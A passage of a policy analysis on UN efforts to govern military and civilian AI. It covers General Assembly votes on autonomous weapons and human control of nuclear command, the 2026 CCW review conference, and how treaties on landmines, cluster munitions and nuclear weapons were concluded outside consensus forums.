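Disarmament texts start in the First Committee, which is open to every member state. It meets each autumn, approves drafts by simple majority, and recommends them to the full Assembly, called the plenary. In 2025 it adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The same governments vote again in the plenary, so the vote totals change mainly because some delegations miss one of the meetings.

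Several organisations publish the committee's voting results. They include the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The table lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

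| Text | Main request | First Committee | Plenary | Nuclear-armed states voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (78/241) | Report by the secretary-general | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | India, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | Consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | Completion of draft elements in Geneva | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
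| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163–5, abstentions not reported | No result reported | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee vote) |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | Report by the secretary-general | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, 2025 | Three days of exchanges in Geneva | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
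| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Sources differ on how many states voted in favour of the 2025 military AI text in committee. Michael Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives 166, while Reaching Critical Will gives 163.

The 2026 vote of 163 to 5 was a committee vote, although Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a vote by the General Assembly. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross that places it in the First Committee. UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reports that the plenary was expected to take up another of the committee's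 2026 texts, on nuclear disarmament, in early December. Published accounts give no plenary result for the autonomous weapons text.

The requests on autonomous weapons became more ambitious each year. The first led to a report by the secretary-general, António Guterres, that drew on the views of more than 73 countries. The second opened consultations to all UN members. It did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The third asked the parties to the Geneva weapons convention to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the fourth called for the negotiations themselves.

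Some governments changed their votes. According to the German newspaper report *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*, the United States voted for the first text in committee and Israel abstained. By 2025 both were voting no. India voted against the 2023 resolution but neither opposed nor abstained in the 2025 plenary. China abstained in both the 2023 committee vote and the 2025 plenary. A count of more than 160 votes is therefore weak evidence of whether the states with the most advanced militaries would join a treaty.

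The United States also reversed its vote on the broader military AI resolution, which it had supported in 2024. The text it opposed asked for three days of informal discussion. The United States said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", as Klare reports. It added that trying to settle AI's future at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

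### Why "demands" creates no duty

The nuclear-command text had the strongest wording and the least support. According to the United Nations, the Assembly "demanded" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command them, including systems that use AI. It won the votes of 61 per cent of the UN's members, which was still far more than two-thirds of those voting. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not.

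When the General Assembly "demands" something, it is still making a recommendation, though a more emphatic one. The Security Council can create a legal duty by using the same word under Chapter VII. In March 2022, for example, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia stop using force against Ukraine. Russia already had a legal duty to stop, but it came from the Charter's ban on the use of force rather than from the resolution.

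The milder military AI text had one binding effect, inside the UN. The Assembly "decided" in that text to hold the Geneva exchanges, and UN officials had to organise them because the Assembly controls its own meetings.

Britain, France and the United States voted against the nuclear-command text, although they had said in a joint paper in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They probably objected less to human control than to the Assembly setting terms for their command systems, and to a text that looks forward to abolishing the weapons. But a government that keeps humans in control as a matter of policy can change that policy without breaking international law, which it could not do under a treaty requiring human control.

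### Setting agendas and building custom

Assembly votes can still help to make law, partly by showing what states believe the law already is. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Assembly had requested, the International Court of Justice said that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of customary law, depending on their content and the conditions in which states adopted them. The Assembly had declared in 1961 that using nuclear weapons violated the Charter, and had repeated this in later resolutions. The Court found that these resolutions did not establish a customary ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

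The 2025 nuclear-command text has the same weakness. Fifty-three states voted no or abstained, and the opponents included most of the states whose conduct would have to establish the custom. Parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control on 4 December 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The autonomous-weapons texts have broader support, but their request to negotiate a rule suggests that states do not think they already have one.

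A unanimous declaration can carry more weight, especially if the leading powers want it. In 1963 the Assembly adopted principles for outer space that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made much of their content binding on its parties. The leading powers have no similar agreement on AI security.

The Assembly's votes can also put pressure on other forums. In November 2026, a month after its First Committee called for negotiations, parties to the Geneva weapons convention agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews reports that they left open whether it would be binding. The votes probably helped keep the talks moving, but they could not override the convention's consensus rule. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations itself, as it has done for other weapons and for cybercrime.

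### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly handles civilian AI separately, and governments agreed easily at first. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions without a vote, one led by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one led by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

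The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may come from any country. One of its two co-chairs comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publishes an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It has no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

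The Assembly no longer had consensus when it appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel could start work without American support because the Assembly can create its own bodies without any permanent member's consent. But the Panel may find it harder to learn about frontier models if the United States, where most of their developers are based, rejects its role.

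The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres launched it in September 2025 at a meeting that covered AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses, as Klare describes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). The resolution provided for full sessions in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. At these sessions, the Panel presents its report and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. The co-chairs then consult governments on common priorities to prepare for a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The report and summary can influence a later negotiation, but neither body's mandate lets it turn them into law.

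The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. They can still cover much of AI security, including accidents at commercial developers such as the Medicare breach, but autonomous weapons would be outside their remit. It is less clear how they should treat a frontier model that a company sells to both hospitals and an army, or a civilian model that a foreign intelligence service steals.

In November 2026 governments again disagreed over the UN's role in civilian AI. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews reported that, according to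 Russia's deputy ambassador, the draft also warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

Some opponents objected to the procedure rather than the draft's substance. The European Union said the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the issues. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, while the United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted yes but wanted the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue respected. Zambia abstained because no money had been secured for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. If those countries cannot afford to attend, the Assembly loses part of its advantage over smaller forums.

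### UNIDIR's centre and forum on military AI

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva has taken up some of the military questions that the Panel and Dialogue leave out. In mid-2026 it set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had helped fund it, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). The United States and Russia were therefore paying for research on military AI while voting against Assembly texts on the subject. They may find it easier to support an institute that cannot negotiate rules for them.

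UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on military AI within the centre on 22 October, with people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Geiss was vague about what it would do. One related project will produce voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, and another will study how armed groups misuse the technology. Geiss said these groups already use AI to help plan and carry out operations. The work could give negotiators better evidence and some ready-made wording, but UNIDIR has no authority to make them use either.

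### What a majority could do with the incident-reporting rule

The Assembly could recommend the incident-reporting rule to every state and create a UN register for the warnings. In 1991 it set up a similar register for arms transfers, the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and asked governments to report their imports and exports every year. More than 120 states did so at the peak in the early 2000s, but far fewer did later. A voluntary AI register would face the same problem, and governments would have the most reason to withhold their most embarrassing incidents.

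Under Article 96 of the Charter, the Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what existing law requires, and no permanent member can veto the request. In the Corfu Channel case, the court found that Albania should have warned approaching ships about mines in its waters. The Assembly could ask whether a government that learns of an AI agent's intrusion into another country's systems has a similar duty to warn. The opinion would not be binding, but it would interpret binding law.

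To make the full rule binding, the Assembly would have to open treaty negotiations. A two-thirds majority could start the talks over American objections, but the United States could still refuse to join the treaty.

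## The weapons convention in Geneva and the 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have done most of their work on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Unlike the General Assembly, its parties can write binding law. But they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a new rule. Thirteen years after taking up autonomous weapons, they have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty on them.

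### A framework with separate protocols

The convention's restrictions on weapons are all in protocols attached to it. Its own articles cover when it applies, how states join and how they can add to it. The three original protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

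A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and it can decline the others. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that have done so. The United States joined in 1995 but did not accept the protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers until 2009.

Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference on it. The conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus. The parties now make all their decisions by consensus, including those on the agenda and the order of speakers.

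### Why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded

The parties adopted the laser protocol in Vienna in October 1995, at their first review conference. It forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as a lasting loss that leaves eyesight below 20/200 in both eyes. Lasers that measure distance or guide bombs remain lawful, even if they blind someone by accident. The protocol doesn't forbid making blinding laser weapons, and it doesn't provide for inspections. More than 100 states have accepted it, and armies have largely complied.

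A change of position by the United States, the leading military power, explains the ban on blinding lasers better than the consensus rule alone, because the same conference deadlocked over landmines under that rule. Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for a ban since 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had gathered evidence from eye specialists, but the Pentagon had its own laser programmes and resisted. On 1 September 1995, six weeks before the vote in Vienna, the US defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind permanently. By then a Chinese company was offering one for sale, so American soldiers could expect to be among the victims.

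The ban also required armies to give up little. Few had the banned weapons, none depended on them, and the drafters had exempted the lasers that armies did use. By contrast, armies had stockpiled landmines by the million and built their defences around them.

Autonomous weapons have more in common with mines than with blinding lasers. Armies are already investing heavily in them, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). They are also harder to distinguish from other weapons. A blinding laser is a distinct device, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets.

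### From informal meetings to a draft

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene informal meetings of experts, which took place in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to delegations from every party, and it also works by consensus.

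In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States developing such weapons should also consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring them. The principles created no legal duties and mostly restated existing ones.

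The November 2023 mandate came closer to lawmaking. It required the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Netherlands and You, a Dutch government site. An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that didn't could work on the same draft and postpone their argument. The parties settled this mandate behind closed doors because Russia had objected to observers and forced the whole meeting into informal session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* (CCW is the convention's abbreviation).

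The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations found wording they could accept. Delegations argued most over the role of people. Many, including Australia, Brazil, Germany and Britain, wanted to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said the laws of war contain no such requirement.

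Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 parties, enough for the majority that Article 8 requires to convene a conference.

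### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. For years, governments had found the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) the hardest part to agree on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, covers any combination of weapons and technical components that work as one system and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The delegations had accepted this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text was agreed until all of it was.

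The definition does not mention AI. It covers some older automatic defences, such as ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves, but seems to leave out software that proposes targets for a person to approve. That is a large omission, since Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing a Guardian report.

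Delegations described the rest of the agreed text at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of the meeting. France said the text keeps a two-part approach, prohibiting some systems and regulating the others. The prohibitions come from the existing laws of war, so the weapons they cover would be unlawful even without a new text. The group had already agreed in 2023 that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with those laws, and its later drafts also named weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering.

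The regulations apply to systems that a force could use lawfully. In den Bosch said they require control and human judgement, so that a force can comply with the law. They also contain measures to deal with responsibility when something goes wrong and to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures depend on people being able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Most of the text's new content would have been in these regulations, and delegations cut this part the most. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

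France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of weapons after modification and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The ICRC wants two bans that would go beyond existing law, one on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and one on those that target people. The September text appears to contain neither ban.

The report was not binding, as Panama pointed out at the same meeting. It recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

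### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the Geneva talks, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Only about a dozen states supported that deadline. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower version, for a binding protocol by 2028.

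Russia first contested who could speak. It objected mainly to the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. In the week before the conference, two annual meetings on mines and unexploded munitions ended without even an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026) sets out Russia's terms, under which observers would speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Britain also objected.

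The dispute was not new. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that in 2025 Australia submitted a paper on behalf of itself and 49 other states that opposed attempts to exclude observers, and that the year's annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda and halted proceedings before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Swiss president of the conference moved the talks into closed informal sessions for much of the week. This bypassed Russia's veto on the agenda but kept the observers out, as Russia had wanted. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of states that are not parties to the convention.

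The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. In a September statement, it had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. Bonnie Docherty, an adviser at Human Rights Watch who worked on earlier weapons treaties, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

The wording then weakened step by step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he quotes the successive drafts.

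| Time | Wording under discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and its product in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
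| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | Part of the text openly non-binding |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | No presumption of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing on legal force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

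HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes delegates huddled around Russia's representative before midnight. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

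Diplomats disagree about how much of this was Russia's doing. One told the news agency AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Others told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. The final text suited the United States well, which had asked for more time and no commitment to binding rules, and Russia's obstruction spared it from having to block the majority itself. The United States did compromise on timing, accepting two years instead of the five it had wanted.

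### What the adopted words leave open

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under the laws of war, and the expert group is to report back in 2028. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, though campaigners were dismayed that it replaced "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. But everyone understood that a convention would be binding, whereas an "instrument" may not be, since the word can refer to a protocol, a declaration or a handbook.

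The decision leaves the experts to recommend the instrument's legal status and does not set a binding text as the goal. They may recommend a binding protocol, as Anews reports, so the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was right to tell reporters that the way to a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed".

But a binding protocol is still a long way off, and Russia or the United States could block it at several points. The experts would have to agree by consensus on the content, and then on recommending that it become a protocol. The parties would then have to adopt the protocol, also by consensus. Even then, Russia and the United States could decline to accept it.

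### Where China and the European states stood

Reporters could not watch most of the talks and relied on what diplomats told them, which may be why their accounts conflict. The Guardian's report, as Antena 3 relays it, contradicts itself. It says that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported or were open to a new protocol, but then lists Britain, France and Germany, with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the powers that opposed a new binding law. In Politico's more precise account, two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

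In 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a paper in support of moving towards negotiations, which more than 40 states backed, including France and Germany. In September 2026 France told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, and that it would work with others towards something all could accept. France could therefore truthfully say that it supported negotiations without insisting on a fully binding result. The same seems to be true of Germany, though the evidence for its position in November is what the diplomats told Politico. Neither country should be counted as an opponent of any new rule or as a firm supporter of the seven countries' treaty.

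Britain did not join the 2025 paper. In its September statement, it praised the convention and asked for a mandate with "broad support", but did not mention binding law. According to Common Dreams, the Scottish newspaper The National reported three days before the conference that Britain had declined to back a treaty. This fits Politico's account. Other European countries went further than France. Austria wanted a protocol, and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, said it wanted a legally binding instrument, possibly alongside political commitments.

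China's position is still uncertain, and Russia's refusal meant that China never had to commit to one. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and called for a mandate that everyone could accept, but said nothing about legal force. It then abstained on the Assembly's October call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China's stance was a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. But a paper it submitted in 2022 defined the unacceptable kind as weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn beyond what their makers expect, and few armies would want such weapons. China could therefore have been open to a protocol, as the Guardian reported, without accepting limits on the weapons it is developing.

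### Whether consensus is worth its price

Supporters of the consensus rule point out that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are all parties to the convention. These states could refuse to join a text adopted over their objections, and it might then restrain only armies that posed little danger. India, Japan and South Korea all told the September meeting that the work should stay in the convention for roughly this reason. Even South Africa, which wanted treaty negotiations, warned against moving them elsewhere. The September report gives this argument some support, because Russia and the United States accepted a common description of autonomous weapons and some need for human control. A majority could not have obtained that by outvoting them.

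The 1995 protocol also shows that a rule acceptable to the military powers can work. But those powers had decided to accept it before the final vote, and the procedure did little to persuade them.

On the other side, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible", as Løvold quotes her. A state that can block any decision by withholding agreement gains far more leverage than its arguments warrant. The fight over observers is an example, and it also prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing protocols, which Nakamitsu called "very unfortunate", according to Africanews.

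The convention's structure makes the consensus rule harder to defend. Each state accepts protocols one by one, so Russia could have avoided being bound without a veto, by letting the others write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then declining to join. The veto let it stop everyone else from making law under the convention. Governments have reasons to want that power, because a treaty that most states join can stigmatise a weapon and may in time help to form customary international law. But those reasons justify a veto less strongly than a state's right not to be bound without its consent would.

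The parties to the convention last agreed to restrict a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. The 2003 protocol obliges parties to clear unexploded munitions, so the Guardian was slightly too harsh when it reported that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. On that record, requiring consensus has been worth its drawbacks only when the leading military powers already wanted a rule or had little to lose from it. Neither condition holds for Russia or the United States on autonomous weapons.

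Article 8 offers one way to apply pressure from inside the convention. Panama raised this option in September. If the 66 parties that say they are ready to negotiate all asked for a conference, the secretary-general would have to call one. Russia could not prevent the conference, but it could still claim a veto over the protocol by pointing to the way states adopted the convention in 1980.

### Why this forum could not adopt the incident-reporting rule

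The incident-reporting rule would fail here even without a veto, because most of its subject matter falls outside the convention. The convention covers conventional weapons in armed conflict, which excludes the Medicare breach and most other incidents the rule is meant to catch, such as the theft of a model. The expert group's mandate is narrower and covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

The parties could change the mandate only by consensus, and Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for any new restriction on autonomous weapons, let alone on commercial software.

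A small part of the rule could fit in the convention. The 1996 mines rules require parties to report every year on how they apply them, and the 2003 protocol requires forces to record the munitions they use and pass on the details after the fighting. A future protocol could likewise require a state to report when an autonomous weapon attacks something its operators did not intend, and to warn other states that use the same system. Armies would be reluctant to reveal such failures during a war. The United States has so far offered only voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Even if both agreed to such a duty, it would cover only weapons used in war.

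## Weapons treaties made after consensus failed

When one state blocks a weapons treaty in a forum that works by consensus, the others can finish it somewhere else. Since 1996 governments have done this with treaties on nuclear tests, landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. All but the test ban are in force, and none of them binds the United States or Russia.

### The Conference on Disarmament and the test ban

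The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the permanent body for negotiating global disarmament treaties. It has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states, and makes every decision by consensus, even on its annual programme of work. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and came close to completing a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but it has not concluded a treaty since. Pakistan has long refused to negotiate a ban on producing more material for nuclear weapons because, it says, the ban would lock in India's larger supply. Russia and China want a treaty on weapons in space, which the United States opposes. Members have often refused to negotiate on one subject unless talks also begin on another, so a dispute over one can block both.

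India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, after more than two years of negotiation. It complained that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for giving up their weapons. It also objected to the clause on entry into force, which required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India. India had no veto in the General Assembly, so Australia took an identical text there, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

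The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still contains the clause India disliked, which requires 44 specific states to ratify it before it enters into force. Some 178 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 have not, so it has never entered into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty that needed American and Chinese ratification could be blocked in the same way. Without such a clause, it could enter into force quickly, but perhaps without the countries where most frontier developers work.

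Even so, the test ban has had some effect. Its signatories built a worldwide monitoring network that detected all six North Korean tests, and from the Assembly's vote to the end of 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested. The treaty is part of the reason other countries did not test, most plausibly for France and China, which both stopped in 1996 as the talks ended. Britain, Russia and the United States had stopped several years earlier.

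### Four ways round a block

The table gives approximate numbers of parties for early 2026.

| Treaty | Who started it | Voting rule and result | Parties | Major military powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Canada | Two-thirds if needed; adopted without a vote | 161 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway | Two-thirds if needed; adopted without a vote | 112 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
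| Arms trade, 2013 | Britain and six other states | Consensus failed; Assembly voted 154–3–23 | Nearly 120 | India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | Two-thirds; adopted 122–1–1 | About 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The landmine treaty followed the 1996 talks under the Geneva weapons convention, which tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. On the last day, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Governments had to endorse that aim before they could participate fully in the Oslo negotiations. The United States took part and asked for an exemption for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States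 could not block the treaty because the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

Norway copied the method ten years later, after the weapons convention failed to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. China, Russia and the United States stayed away from the final talks in Dublin, but America's allies still obtained a clause in the treaty that lets their soldiers fight alongside forces that use the weapons. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions also leaves out some advanced shells that European armies had bought. The United States then backed a weaker protocol in the weapons convention, with support from Russia and China. About 50 governments blocked it in 2011 because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had just banned.

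In 2009 the Obama administration agreed to join talks on the Arms Trade Treaty only if they worked by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria used that rule to block the text in March 2013. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway, since nobody had defined consensus, but Russia objected. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the text by vote. The treaty forbids exports that a government knows will be used for genocide or certain war crimes, and requires a risk assessment for others. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, a rare case of a major power entering such a treaty late. Joining required relatively little of China, because each exporter judges the risks for itself. The United States signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it would not ratify.

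Supporters of the nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly from the start. In December 2016, the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations, under rules that let two-thirds of the participants adopt a text. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies boycotted the negotiations. The Netherlands took part and cast the only vote against the treaty.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, finds that the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban processes shared a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and openness to campaigners and survivors. It recommends the same for autonomous weapons. These features explain well how governments finished the treaties so fast. But the governments had a common purpose largely because the states that disagreed were absent or outnumbered, which also explains why those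 states are missing from the treaties.

### Whether the treaties change states that stay out

Campaigners reply that a ban can stigmatise a weapon so much that even states that have not joined the treaty give it up. Under the law of treaties, the ban does not bind those states, so any such effect would have to come through reputation, markets and military planning.

The landmine treaty provides the best evidence that such treaties can influence states that don't join them. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, now lists about a dozen. Those that stopped include non-parties such as Israel and the United States, and open trade in the mines has almost disappeared. The United States also stopped deploying the mines over time and cut its stockpile, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes.

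American restraint began before the treaty. Congress banned exports in 1992, five years earlier, and American forces had last used the mines on a large scale in 1991. The treaty probably helped to keep that restraint in place, but it did not last. President Biden limited the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2022, then sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to his limits.

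Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The United States suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia in 2016, after their use in Yemen. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them that August, after orders had fallen and while many investors were avoiding the industry. In 2023, the United States sent large numbers of cluster shells to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary shells.

The effect on wartime use is weaker still. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022 and fired cluster munitions into Ukrainian cities. Myanmar is also outside the landmine treaty, and its army uses mines widely. The nuclear ban has had no visible effect on the nine nuclear-armed states it was aimed at, all of which are modernising their arsenals.

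Weapons treaties can make a weapon harder to sell and finance, and easier for militaries to give up when they have a substitute. They have done much less to restrain countries that have not joined and believe they need the weapon to win a war.

### The withdrawals since 2025

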